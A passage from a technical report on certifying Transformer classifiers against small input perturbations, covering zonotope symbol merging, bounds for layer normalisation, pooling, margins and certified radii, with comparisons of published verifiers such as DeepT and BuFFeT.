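x₁ = 1 + 2ε₁ + 0.4ε₄,

x₂ = 2 − ε₁ + 0.5ε₅.

The merge leaves both ranges unchanged, but the bounds become looser when a later layer combines x₁ and x₂. Before the merge, the two 0.3ε₂ terms cancelled in x₁ − x₂, so the difference stayed within 3.3 of its centre. After the merge, the bound is 3.9.

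The loss of precision can be greater when more than two quantities share a symbol. Suppose 256 entries share a symbol with the same coefficient g, and the next layer adds them with random plus and minus signs. The terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical coefficient of about 16g. If the verifier has replaced the shared symbol with 256 separate ones, nothing cancels and together they contribute 256g.

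The number k determines how much dependence the rule preserves. With k = 0, the rule becomes the paper's DecorrelateAll, which removes every shared symbol and leaves a box. With a large k, the zonotope changes little, but the rule saves little memory. For a layer with 8,192 entries, the reduced zonotope has up to k + 8,192 symbols, so merging saves memory only if the original had more symbols than that. The paper's "hybrid zonotope" saves space by storing each quantity's independent error as a single number instead of a full column.

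The size of a symbol's coefficients is also an imperfect guide to its importance. A symbol with small coefficients may matter later if the next weight matrix magnifies them, just as the ReLU line with the smallest area may not give the best bound on the final margin. In DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes, the symbols that describe an ℓ2 perturbation share a constraint on their joint ℓ2 norm, and replacing them with independent symbols would discard it. It therefore makes sense to merge only the symbols for approximation errors.

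### Merging around a residual branch

Without residual connections, the verifier could merge symbols whenever there were too many. A residual connection makes the timing important, because two copies of the same quantity exist at once and both must keep the same symbols.

Let x = ε₁ + 0.2ε₂, with f(x) = −0.9x as before, and suppose the verifier is going to remove ε₂. The exact sum x + f(x) stays within 0.12 of zero.

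| When the verifier replaces ε₂ | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1ε₁ + 0.02ε₂ | [−0.12, 0.12] |
| Before the branches split | 0.1ε₁ + 0.02ε₃ | [−0.12, 0.12] |
| Only inside the sub-layer | 0.1ε₁ + 0.2ε₂ − 0.18ε₃ | [−0.48, 0.48] |
| After the addition | 0.1ε₁ + 0.02ε₃ | [−0.12, 0.12] |

Merging inside the sub-layer makes the range four times as wide because the residual branch still contains ε₂, which the new symbol ε₃ can't cancel. The sum also has more symbols than before. A verifier can avoid this by merging at the input of a layer, before the branches split, so that both contain the new symbols.

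The number of symbols peaks inside the sub-layer, where attention and the ReLUs create new ones. The new symbols are safer to merge there than the older ones because the residual branch does not contain them, but merging them still loses the dependence they record between entries of the sub-layer's output. The verifier has to keep the older symbols until the branches meet again, so it needs enough memory to store both.

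### A fixed number of symbols per token

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids the accumulation when it builds its zonotopes. To enclose the input of a later layer, it treats all the earlier layers as one function and replaces that function with a linear approximation at the original input. The coefficients come from the Jacobian, the matrix of the function's derivatives. In the toy example, the derivative of x + f(x) is 0.1, which combines the two branches before the verifier creates any symbols.

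The method keeps the K columns of the Jacobian with the largest sums of absolute values. One remainder per token is meant to cover the dropped columns and the error of the linear approximation, so no token has more than K + 1 symbols. All tokens share the K main symbols, so errors can cancel when attention multiplies queries by keys. The paper uses K = 64 for BERT-tiny and K = 128 for GPT-2. On BERT-tiny, the share of certified outputs stayed between 90% and 96.7% as K varied from 32 to 1,024, so most symbols contributed little in this small model.

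But the published formula wrongly multiplies a token's whole remainder vector by a single symbol, which makes all its entries move together. For example, the dropped columns (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) can together produce an error of (0.1, −0.1), but (0.1, 0.1) times one symbol always gives two equal entries. A sound enclosure would need a separate symbol for each entry. If the software follows the formula, some of its certificates may be invalid, and the low symbol count comes partly from leaving out reachable points.

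### Pairs of positions in linear bounds

Linear bounds have no noise symbols, but a fully backward method needs a lot of memory for the matrices that link pairs of positions in attention. With 256 entries per word, the 1,024 matrices for a 32-word sentence hold 67 million coefficients for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. One matrix per position would require only 2.1 million for each.

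The verifier also has to repeat the work, because it runs separate backward passes from each layer whose ranges it needs. With N layers, the number of pairs of a starting layer and an earlier layer grows as N². With n words, each pair involves up to n² matrices, so Shi and colleagues find that the total grows as N²n².

Residual connections do not add to this count, because the residual branch links each position only to itself. Its coefficients go into the matrices for equal positions, which the verifier needs anyway.

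### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

The mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues avoids the matrices for pairs of positions by switching from backward to forward propagation at attention. The verifier first bounds the input of an attention sub-layer with linear functions of the perturbed word embeddings, then carries these bounds forward through the queries, keys, scores, softmax and weighted values. If the adversary can change only one word, each position needs two coefficient matrices, one per bound, regardless of sentence length.

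In the rest of the layer, positions don't interact, so the verifier can use backward propagation with one matrix per position. When a backward pass reaches an attention output, the verifier substitutes the functions it has already computed there instead of going back through attention. The number of matrices then grows as N²n instead of N²n².

This shortcut preserves less of the dependence between the two branches of the residual connection around attention. A fully backward method adds the branches' coefficients at the attention input. The mixed scheme expresses the attention branch directly in terms of the word embeddings, so it can add the coefficients only there. Any gap in the bounds on the attention input can then count in both branches, as it did for the forward method in the y − 0.9y example.

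In their small-model tests, Shi and colleagues also included a fully forward method. These are the average certified radii for Yelp reviews with one word perturbed under the ℓ2 norm.

| Method | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully forward | 0.599 | 12.4 s |
| Fully backward | 0.947 | 140.4 s |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 s |

The mixed scheme took about twice as long as the forward method and certified a radius 58% larger, almost as large as the fully backward method's. For models of this size, nearly all the benefit of backward propagation therefore came from the parts of the network outside attention.

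Residual connections may be one reason the mixed scheme seems to do worse in deeper networks. Each additional layer adds a residual connection around attention where the same gap can count twice, and the gaps grow with depth.

The speed advantage also depends on how many words the adversary can change. For a 32-word sentence, the forward functions need 32 matrices for each of the two bounds if one word is perturbed, and 1,024 if all of them are, as in a synonym attack on the whole sentence. That is as many as a backward pass through attention needs. Zonotopes don't have this problem, because a synonym set needs only a few input symbols per word and most symbols in later layers come from approximations anyway.

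An attack on an image usually perturbs every patch, so the forward functions again need a matrix for every pair of positions. Shao and colleagues let each pixel vary within its own interval and use backward substitution from the output scores to the pixels. They report that this scales to vision Transformers on six datasets of text in images.

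## Layer normalisation

In the original Transformer, every residual sum goes straight into a layer normalisation, which acts on each position's vector of d numbers separately:

LN(x) = g · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + b.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation (which includes a small smoothing constant ε), multiplies by a learned vector g and adds b. Every step is affine except the division, which loosens the bounds so much that many researchers have removed it from the networks they certify.

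### Subtracting the mean

Shao and colleagues write the centring step as a single matrix multiplication,

x − μ = (I − J/d)x,

where I is the identity matrix and J is a d × d matrix of ones. Zonotopes and backward linear bounds therefore lose nothing here. In a zonotope, the verifier subtracts from each noise symbol's coefficients their own mean. A symbol that moves all d entries by the same amount disappears.

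Intervals lose precision if the verifier subtracts the mean as a separate step. LeanCert's *Transformer Components*, the documentation for a set of formally verified interval rules, warns about this with an example. If every entry of x lies in [0.9, 1.1], so does the mean, and interval subtraction gives [−0.2, 0.2] for the difference. The documentation gives the correct answer as exactly 0, which holds if all the entries are equal. If four entries vary independently, the true range is [−0.15, 0.15].

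Take the vector x = (1.3, 0.7, 1.1, 0.9) and let each entry vary by up to 0.2. The mean is 1. The first centred value is

x₁ − μ = 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.25x₃ − 0.25x₄,

so it can vary by 0.15 + 3 · 0.05 = 0.3. The same holds for the others, and the centred values are (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1), each uncertain by 0.3. Subtracting the mean's interval from each entry's interval would have given an uncertainty of 0.4.

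### Bounds for the square and the square root

To compute the standard deviation, the network squares the centred values, averages the squares, adds ε and takes the square root. The verifier bounds the squares and the root with straight lines. It then bounds the reciprocal of the standard deviation as it does in softmax, and bounds the product of this reciprocal and each centred value with the planes it uses for attention scores.

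The square bends upwards. On a range [l, u], the chord lies above it and the tangent at any point t lies below it:

2tx − t² ≤ x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The midpoint is the natural choice for t. The tangent there has the same slope as the chord, which also suits zonotopes. But the tangent can fall below zero, which may make the lower bound on the variance negative and the square root undefined. On [0.1, 0.7], for example, the midpoint tangent is 0.8x − 0.16, which is −0.08 at x = 0.1.

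Shi and colleagues therefore require the lower line to be non-negative over the whole range. For a positive range, this means t ≤ 2l, so the verifier should take the midpoint or 2l, whichever is smaller. Their appendix prints the larger of the two, which contradicts the condition derived there. The limit changes the choice only when u is more than three times l. On [0.1, 0.7], the choice is t = 0.2, and the line 0.4x − 0.04 is exactly zero at x = 0.1. The rule for negative ranges is the mirror image.

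If zero lies strictly inside the range, only t = 0 satisfies the condition. The lower line is then the constant 0, which shows only that the square is non-negative.

The square root bends downwards, so the chord and the tangent change places. For v in [l, u] with midpoint m,

(v + √(lu)) / (√l + √u) ≤ √v ≤ (v + m) / (2√m).

### When the variance bound reaches zero

In the example, the four centred values have the ranges

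[0, 0.6], [−0.6, 0], [−0.2, 0.4] and [−0.4, 0.2].

Every range reaches zero, so the lower bound for every square is zero, and so is the lower bound for the variance. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the verifier knows only that the denominator is at least √0.00001 ≈ 0.0032. The first centred value can be as large as 0.6, so the first normalised value is at most

0.6 / 0.0032 ≈ 190.

When four values are normalised, none of the results can exceed √3 ≈ 1.73. Centred values sum to zero, so if one of them is a, the other three sum to −a and their squares sum to at least a²/3. The variance is then at least (a² + a²/3)/4 = a²/3, so a divided by the standard deviation is at most √3. For d values, the limit is √(d − 1).

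The bound gets worse very quickly as the ranges approach zero. The table uses the smallest possible square in each range.

| Uncertainty of each centred value | Lower bound on the variance | Upper bound on the first output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0325 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 7.06 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 190 |

In the last row, the result is determined entirely by the smoothing constant ε, which does not depend on the input. With ε = 10⁻¹², the same calculation would give 600,000.

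A verifier can replace 190 with √3, since both are valid upper bounds. This tightens the interval but not the linear functions, which the verifier needs in later layers to track dependence. The denominator here ranges from 0.0032 to 0.51. At the original input it is 0.224, so its reciprocal is 4.5, but the chord that bounds the reciprocal from above is about 180 there.

Two separate errors produce the bound of 190. The first is computing the variance as if all four centred values could be zero at once. Each can reach zero separately, but x₁ is at least 1.1 and x₂ is at most 0.9, so the smallest possible variance is 0.005. Using that value would lower the bound to about 8.5. The second error is combining the largest numerator with the smallest denominator, although no input produces both. This accounts for the remaining gap, from 8.5 to 1.73. Interval bounds on softmax weights can exceed 1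 for the same reason.

### Bounding the standard deviation as a whole

The first error is avoidable. The standard deviation is the length of the centred vector divided by √d, and lengths have a simple linear lower bound. Let c₀ be the centred vector at the original input and σ₀ its standard deviation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a dot product by the product of the two lengths, gives

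σ ≥ (c₀ · x) / (dσ₀).

In the example, c₀ · x is at least 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.04, so σ is at least 0.04/(4 · 0.224) ≈ 0.045. The bound on the first output falls from 190 to about 13, which is still far above √3 but no longer depends noticeably on ε.

The difference is larger for long vectors and ℓ2 perturbations. Suppose a vector has 256 centred entries that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the adversary can move the vector by a total distance of 2. Any single entry can move by almost 2, so about 95% of the entries' ranges include zero. Squaring the entries one at a time gives a lower bound of about 0.11 on the standard deviation. But the adversary has to divide the distance among all the entries, so the true minimum is 1 − 2/√256 = 0.875, which is exactly the value the linear bound above gives.

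This calculation applies directly where the perturbation is still a ball, for instance at a normalisation just after the embedding. In later layers the verifier would have to use its current description of the set, and the gain could be smaller. The verifier would also still have to multiply each centred value by an uncertain reciprocal.

### Certified radii with and without the division

Shi and colleagues took a simpler approach and removed the division. Their layer computes g · (x − μ) + b, which this report calls centring-only normalisation. To measure the effect, they trained classifiers with standard normalisation, centring only and no normalisation, and certified each against changes to one word's embedding. The table gives their averages for the ℓ2 norm over ten correctly classified test sentences. The attack distance is the distance to the nearest word that changes the label.

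| Dataset, layers | Normalisation | Accuracy (%) | Attack distance | Certified radius | Radius as share of attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | Standard | 91.7 | 15.384 | 0.019 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 | Centring only | 91.5 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% |
| Yelp, 1 | None | 91.4 | 0.905 | 0.447 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 | Standard | 92.0 | 15.507 | 0.002 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 | Centring only | 91.5 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% |
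| Yelp, 2 | None | 91.5 | 1.042 | 0.154 | 15% |
| SST, 1 | Standard | 83.0 | 15.630 | 0.013 | 0.082% |
| SST, 1 | Centring only | 83.2 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% |
| SST, 1 | None | 83.0 | 0.628 | 0.447 | 71% |
| SST, 2 | Standard | 82.5 | 15.649 | 0.003 | 0.017% |
| SST, 2 | Centring only | 83.5 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% |
| SST, 2 | None | 83.5 | 0.610 | 0.306 | 50% |

For a one-layer network on Yelp, removing the division by the standard deviation makes the certified radius about 25 times as large, from 0.019 to 0.483. This understates the effect because distances between words differ greatly between the two networks. The nearest word that changes the label is 15.4 away in the standard network and 1.0 away in the centring-only network. As a share of that distance, the radius rises from 0.13% to 48%, a factor of about 370. The share also rises for the other norms, from 0.011% to 13% for ℓ1 and from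 0.17% to 27% for ℓ∞.

The scale of the attack distances probably comes from the normalisation. These networks also normalise right after the embedding. A normalised vector of 256 numbers has length √256 = 16 before g and b rescale it, and all four standard networks have attack distances close to 15.5. This would fit a perturbation applied after the first normalisation, where the division has already fixed the length of every word vector.

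The share is also an imperfect measure, because a point between words may change the label at a shorter distance than any word does. In the centring-only network, the certificate rules out adversarial points closer than about half the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. In the standard network, the nearest adversarial point could be anywhere between 0.019 and 15.4 away, so the low share could partly reflect a network that is more fragile between words. An attack that searched the embedding space directly would narrow this range. But the zero bound on the variance is enough to explain very weak certificates even for a robust network, and this is the explanation Shi and colleagues give.

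Adding a second layer also hurts the standard networks more than the centring-only ones. The share falls by a factor of about eight on Yelp and five on SST for the standard networks, compared with 3.4 and 1.4 for centring only. The loose outputs of the first layer's normalisations widen the ranges in the second layer, so even more centred values cross zero there.

### Which network the certificate covers

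The obvious objection to centring-only normalisation is that nobody uses the networks it helps certify. Published models such as BERT also divide by the standard deviation, and this step can't simply be deleted after training. In the four-value example, the centred values have a standard deviation of 0.224, so the division would scale them up by a factor of 4.5, and the next layer's weights were trained on values of that size. Without the division, that layer's queries and keys would both be 4.5 times too small (ignoring biases) and its attention scores 20 times too small, so attention would spread almost evenly over all positions. Removing the division therefore requires training a new network, and a certificate for the new network does not apply to the old one.

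Shi and colleagues reply that accuracy hardly changes. The centring-only networks are 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points less accurate on Yelp, and 0.2 and 1.0 points more accurate on SST. This is a good answer for someone who can choose which network to deploy. For them, using centring only is a design decision, like choosing ReLU over GELU. They can deploy the network they certified, and the certificate is as valid as any other.

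The answer is less well supported for Transformers in general. In the same experiment, networks with no normalisation did about as well as the other two. Normalisation evidently contributes little to classifiers with one or two layers on these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether centring is an adequate substitute where normalisation does matter. Centring alone does not control the size of the vectors, which is much of the reason for normalising. It is an affine map, so a verifier or a designer could absorb it into the surrounding weights.

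Liu and colleagues' centring-only classifiers with one, two, three and six layers reached 82.6%, 83.2%, 82.3% and 83.1% accuracy on SST, and between 91.2% and 91.4% on Yelp. So six layers can be trained without the division, but the six-layer networks are hardly better than the one-layer ones, which means that extra depth helps little on these datasets. Removing normalisation from large pre-trained models often makes their training fail. Shi and colleagues left out models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to certify tightly.

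### What later verifiers did with the division

Most later work followed the 2020 paper. *GaLileo* removes the division "for improving certification rates without significantly affecting the performance", and reports that Bonaert and colleagues did the same. If so, the 28-fold gain reported for DeepT and the gains of up to 3.24 times for GaLileo's softmax planes both come from networks in which normalisation is exact. These results show progress on attention, but not how well either method would handle an uncertain standard deviation.

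The exact verifier of Liao and colleagues also used centring only, without dividing by the standard deviation, and ARC-Tran's test network had no layer normalisation. In Ataei's tests on GPT-2, the perturbation starts after this division, so the certificate does not cover the division.

Liu and colleagues say that their standard Transformers omit the variance, but not whether TinyBERT, one of the networks in the BuFFeT experiments, keeps it. This would matter most for TinyBERT because it comes from a model that people use. Their account of the bounding rules covers affine maps, ReLU, products and softmax, but not the square or the square root. However, their software builds on the code of Shi and colleagues, who needed both rules for the experiment above.

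TinyBERT's accuracy of 80.9% on SST, lower than that of all four standard Transformers, is a further clue. A pre-trained model should do better than small networks without pre-training, so Liu and colleagues may have altered TinyBERT and retrained it. Either way, BuFFeT's gain of up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT compares two verifiers on the same network and does not show that the certified radii are large. The gain is good evidence about the division only if the network they tested included it.

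For vision Transformers, Shao and colleagues define the normalisation layer as mean subtraction and treat it as exact. They certified a five-layer vision Transformer with about 700,000 parameters that reads text in photographs, and compared it with two recurrent models of about 500,000 parameters. One recurrent model uses a CTC decoder, which merges repeated letters in the raw output, and the other uses attention to produce letters one at a time. All three models had adversarial training. The table shows the certified percentages averaged over six datasets, with 200 correctly classified images from each.

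| Model | Change per pixel 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, CTC decoder | 96.8 | 72.7 | 39.5 | 49 s |
| Recurrent, attention decoder | 90.7 | 59.8 | 29.3 | 92 s |
| Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 14 s |

At 0.01, the largest change tested on the vision Transformer, the average was 25.8%. Shao and colleagues conclude that vision Transformers seem a better choice when certification has to scale. They attribute the recurrent models' weaker results partly to products of two uncertain quantities in each recurrent step. Standard layer normalisation would have added more such products to the Transformer, one for every entry of every token, each with a reciprocal whose bounds may be very loose. The Transformer in this comparison did not include that division, so standard vision Transformers might not keep the lead.

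### Root-mean-square normalisation

Many recent language models use root-mean-square normalisation, which leaves out the mean and usually the vector b:

RMS(x) = g · x/√((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε).

This version drops the step that a verifier can handle exactly and keeps all the steps it must approximate. Removing the division is also a less attractive workaround here, because it leaves only a fixed rescaling by g, whereas layer normalisation would still have the centring.

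On the other hand, the squares are now those of the original entries, which may be further from zero than the centred ones. In the running example, x = (1.3, 0.7, 1.1, 0.9) with an uncertainty of 0.2 in each entry, the mean of the squares is at least

(1.1² + 0.5² + 0.9² + 0.7²)/4 = 0.69.

The first entry is at most 1.5, so the first output is at most 1.5/√0.69 ≈ 1.81. The true maximum is 1.54. With layer normalisation, the bound for the same inputs was 190.

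Root-mean-square normalisation has this advantage only when the entries share a common offset. If the input were (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) with an uncertainty of 0.3, it would fail in the same way as layer normalisation and also give a bound of 190. The linear lower bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also applies to root-mean-square normalisation, with the original vector in place of the centred one and its root mean square in place of σ₀.

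### Before or after the sub-layer

The position of the normalisation determines how far a loose bound spreads. In the original Transformer, the direct path through a six-layer encoder contains twelve normalisations. If each one doubled the width of the bounds, that path alone would widen them by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096.

GPT-2 normalises the input of each sub-layer instead, so the same doubling would not affect the direct path until the final normalisation after the last layer. The sub-layers still read normalised vectors, though, and add their outputs to the residual path. Errors can therefore still build up along routes through several sub-layers, and the total error depends on how much the sub-layers contribute compared with the direct path.

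Normalising after the addition lets a verifier cut every range back to a fixed limit after each sub-layer. Before rescaling by g and b, no normalised value can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, or about 16 for d = 256, whatever the input. In GPT-2's arrangement, the limit applies only to the sub-layers' inputs, and the ranges on the residual path can keep growing.

Shi and colleagues tested networks with the original arrangement, so their figures measure the effect of the division where it affects both branches. The loss might be smaller with normalisation before the sub-layers, but that would need a separate test. Centring-only normalisation is equally exact in either position. If it comes before a sub-layer, the verifier can multiply the centring matrix and g into the query, key and value weights in advance, which removes the separate normalisation step.

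## Pooling, the classifier and the certified radius

After the last layer, pooling reduces the n × d matrix to a single vector z, and a linear classifier turns z into class scores.

### Pooling

Taking the first row selects entries, and averaging the rows sums them with weights of 1/n. Both operations are affine, so zonotopes and backward linear bounds handle them without losing precision.

First-row pooling also saves work, because the other rows of the last layer's output don't affect the label. The verifier still needs keys and values for every position, but only one query. In the 32-token layer counted earlier, the number of query–key products falls from 262,144 to 8,192 and the number of ReLUs from 16,384 to 512. Averaging requires every row, and the approximation errors aren't guaranteed to cancel. If each of 32 rows has an error of up to 0.1, the average can still be off by 0.1, since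 the proof must cover the case where all the errors have the same sign.

Maximum pooling takes the largest value in each column, which is not an affine operation. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* includes the rule that DeepZ uses for zonotopes. If one input's lower bound is at least as high as every other input's upper bound, that input is always the maximum, so the verifier keeps that input's expression unchanged. Otherwise the rule returns the interval from the largest lower bound to the largest upper bound, written with one new noise symbol.

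The new symbol has no connection to the input. Take x₁ = 1 + ε and x₂ = 0.5 + ε, with ε in [−1, 1]. Their ranges, [0, 2] and [−0.5, 1.5], overlap, so the rule returns 1 + ε_new, although the maximum is always x₁. A verifier can do better here by writing

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The difference x₁ − x₂ is always 0.5, so the ReLU is exact and the result is 1 + ε. With n rows, each column needs n − 1 of these steps.

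BERT adds another nonlinear step before the classifier. It multiplies the first row by a learned matrix and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, to every entry of the result. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On a positive range, Shi and colleagues use the chord as the lower bound and the tangent at the midpoint as the upper bound, and on a negative range they reverse the two.

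If the range contains zero, the lower line passes through the right endpoint of the curve and touches the curve at some point left of zero. The upper line passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve right of zero. A binary search finds the points of contact. On [−1, 1] the lines are

0.816x − 0.055 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.816x + 0.055.

A model with d = 256 needs only 256 of these approximations.

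### Bounding the margin instead of the scores

Suppose the correct class has the score 2 + ε and another class has the score 1 + ε, with ε in [−1, 1]. As intervals, the scores are [1, 3] and [0, 2]. Subtracting the other class's highest score from the correct class's lowest gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin. But the true margin is always 1, because ε cancels.

If the rival's score were 1 − ε instead, its interval would still be [0, 2], but the margin would be 1 + 2ε, which can fall to −1. Both cases have the same intervals, so no method that uses only the intervals can certify the first case without wrongly certifying the second.

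The verifier therefore has to bound the margin itself. If class k has the score w_k·z + b_k, the margin over a rival is

(w_c − w_k)·z + (b_c − b_k).

The difference between the scores of classes c and k is an affine function of z, so the verifier can subtract the two rows of classifier weights in advance and start a backward pass from the coefficients w_c − w_k. For a zonotope, the verifier subtracts the two scores' coefficients for each noise symbol.

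Ataei applies the same subtraction to single attention heads in GPT-2. If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, the difference between two candidate words' rows in the output matrix gives the direction along which a head contributes directly to the margin between those words.

The verifier can ignore a softmax that converts the final scores into probabilities, since this step never changes which class comes first.

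### From a linear bound to a radius

A backward pass ends with a linear function of the perturbed input. Suppose the adversary can change two coordinates by δ₁ and δ₂, and the verifier has shown that

margin ≥ 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂.

At the original input the bound is 1. Within a ball of radius r, the adversary can lower it to 1 − r · D(3, 4), where D is the dual norm from the first section. The bound stays positive as long as r is less than 1/D(3, 4).

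| Norm of the perturbation | Worst change | D(3, 4) | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | All of it in the second coordinate | 4 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | Split in the ratio 3 to 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | The full amount in both coordinates | 7 | 0.143 |

In the one-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, the average certified radius was 1.809 in the ℓ1 norm, 0.483 in ℓ2 and 0.043 in ℓ∞. All three radii come from the same linear function, so a smaller radius in one norm than in another does not mean the network is less robust. In 256 dimensions, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.043 are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.69 from its centre, which is more than the certified ℓ2 radius.

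Since every perturbed word subtracts its own term, two words with the coefficients (3, 4) would halve the ℓ2 radius from 0.2 to 0.1.

The measured radii fit this pattern. When Shi and colleagues perturbed two words instead of one in their three-layer models, the average ℓ2 radius fell from 0.072 to 0.035 on Yelp and from 0.173 to 0.083 on SST. The comparison is approximate because the sentences in the two-word tests were shorter.

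### Why the verifier has to search

Dividing the bound's value at the original input by the dual norm gives a valid radius only if the bound holds that far out. Suppose the margin is 1 − ReLU(x), the original input is 0, and x can vary over [−r, r]. The chord above the ReLU is 0.5(x + r), so

margin ≥ 1 − 0.5r − 0.5x.

For r = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 − 0.5x. This reaches zero at x = 1.5, but 1.5 is not a certified radius, because the margin is already −0.2 at x = 1.2. The verifier drew the chord for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and the chord is an upper bound on the ReLU only there. Redrawing it for r = 1.5 changes the right-hand side to 0.25 − 0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1.5.

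The verifier therefore chooses a radius first, recomputes every relaxation for it and checks whether the lower bound on the margin is positive. Shi et al. and Liu et al. use binary search to find the largest radius that passes. Each test uses the midpoint between the largest radius that has passed and the smallest that has failed. In the example, a search between 0 and 2 fails at 1, where the bound is exactly zero. It then passes at 0.5 and 0.75 and closes in on 1, the true limit. Ten tests narrow the interval's width from 2 to about 0.002. At ten tests per position, a 32-word sentence takes 320 runs of the verifier.

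A network that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one. However, a verifier could in principle fail at one radius and succeed at a slightly larger one, because its rules may give different bounding lines at different radii. The search might then miss the larger radius, but the radius it returns is still valid because the verifier has proved robustness there directly.

In a deep network, the bounds loosen faster than the radius grows. A larger ball widens the ranges in the first layer, which loosens the relaxations there and widens the ranges in the next layer even more. For a single head, Ataei works out how the usable radius depends on the error a user will accept. Reducing the accepted error to a quarter reduces the radius to a quarter if the error is proportional to the radius, but only to half if the error grows with the square of the radius.

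### Certified radii by depth

The main experiments of Shi and colleagues cover classifiers with up to three layers and centring-only normalisation. The previous section gave the radii for one and two layers, and the table adds the three-layer models and the results with interval bounds. All figures are ℓ2 distances averaged over ten sentences per model and every choice of the perturbed word. No valid radius can exceed the attack distance.

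| Dataset, layers | Attack distance | Certified radius | Share of attack distance | Radius with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp, 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SST, 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST, 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST, 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

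The attack distance hardly changes with depth, while the certified radius on Yelp falls to less than a sixth of its one-layer value. This suggests that looser bounds cause most of the decline, although the deeper models could also be more fragile at points between words in the embedding space.

Interval bounds do far worse. With three layers on Yelp, they certify a radius of only 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the linear method's radius is about 100 million times as large. A change of 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would often be lost in single precision, because any embedding entry larger than about 0.02 would round back to its old value.

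The interval radii are also the same for all three norms. The smallest box around a ball of radius r is the cube with sides [−r, r] in every norm, so the verifier starts from the same set each time.

An adversary who can choose which word to change will pick the most vulnerable one, so the smallest radius in each sentence matters more than the average. On Yelp, the smallest radii averaged 0.384, 0.116 and 0.042 for models with one, two and three layers.

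Shi and colleagues consider the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance reasonable, because the attack distance was also about ten times the certified radius in earlier work on feed-forward networks. In the three-layer Yelp model it is 15 times the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm and 53 times in ℓ1, so the comparison already looks less favourable. Ten sentences per model is a small sample, but the certified radius shrinks relative to the attack distance as depth increases, on both datasets and in all three norms.

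### DeepT in deeper networks

Besides the 28-fold gain in average radius, Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT scales well. The later tests on Yelp models, described in the section on softmax, show how much of the gain depends on depth. The table combines results for what appear to be the same models.

| Layers | Mixed method of 2020 | DeepT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 1.4 |
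| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 16 |
| 12 | – | 0.025 | – |

The small ratio at three layers fits the earlier explanation that the 28-fold gain comes mostly from deeper networks. DeepT's bounds also loosen with depth, but more slowly. Its radius falls by a factor of about eight between three and twelve layers.

According to DeepT's code repository, eth-sri's *DeepT*, the experiments that use only the fast variant and the 2020 baseline need a graphics card with at least 11 gigabytes of memory. Reproducing everything requires at least 24 gigabytes, presumably because of the more precise variant.

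### Why the 2020 method is still the baseline

In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with the method of Shi and colleagues, which they called the state of the art, although DeepT had reported much larger radii five years earlier. Including the older method makes sense because BuFFeT changes the planes that bound a product and leaves the rest of the 2020 software in place, so the comparison isolates the effect of the planes.

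This does not explain why they left DeepT out. Its code is public and includes the 2020 baseline and a worked example with six layers, the same depth as BuFFeT's largest models. Memory should not have been an obstacle either, since Liu and colleagues used two A6000 cards with 48 gigabytes each.

For GaLileo there is a practical obstacle, since its original code is not publicly available, as Rezazadeh and Davoodi note.

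The significance of the reported gains depends on the baseline. On six-layer models, BuFFeT's radius is at most 3.6 times the baseline's, while DeepT's was about 16 times the baseline's in the table above. The models and norms differ, so these figures don't show that DeepT would win a direct comparison. But they make it quite possible that DeepT, which dates from 2021, is still the best verifier for deep text classifiers in 2026, at least among those with public code. Running both on BuFFeT's ten models would largely settle the question.

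### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound can turn an inconclusive bound into a certificate by splitting the problem into cases with narrower ranges, which make the relaxations tighter. The verifier splits only the cases that still fail and certifies the input once every remaining case has a positive bound.

One of the margins in the first section was y − 0.5x + 0.6, with y = ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 3]. With the flat lower line for the ReLU, the bound was −0.9. If the verifier splits the range of x at zero, then y = 0 in one case and y = x in the other, so the margin is −0.5x + 0.6 for negative x and 0.5x + 0.6 for positive x. Both cases have a minimum of 0.6, which is the true minimum over the whole range.

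A ReLU needs no approximation after such a split. If ReLU is the network's only nonlinear function, the verifier can keep splitting until no approximation remains, which makes the method complete.

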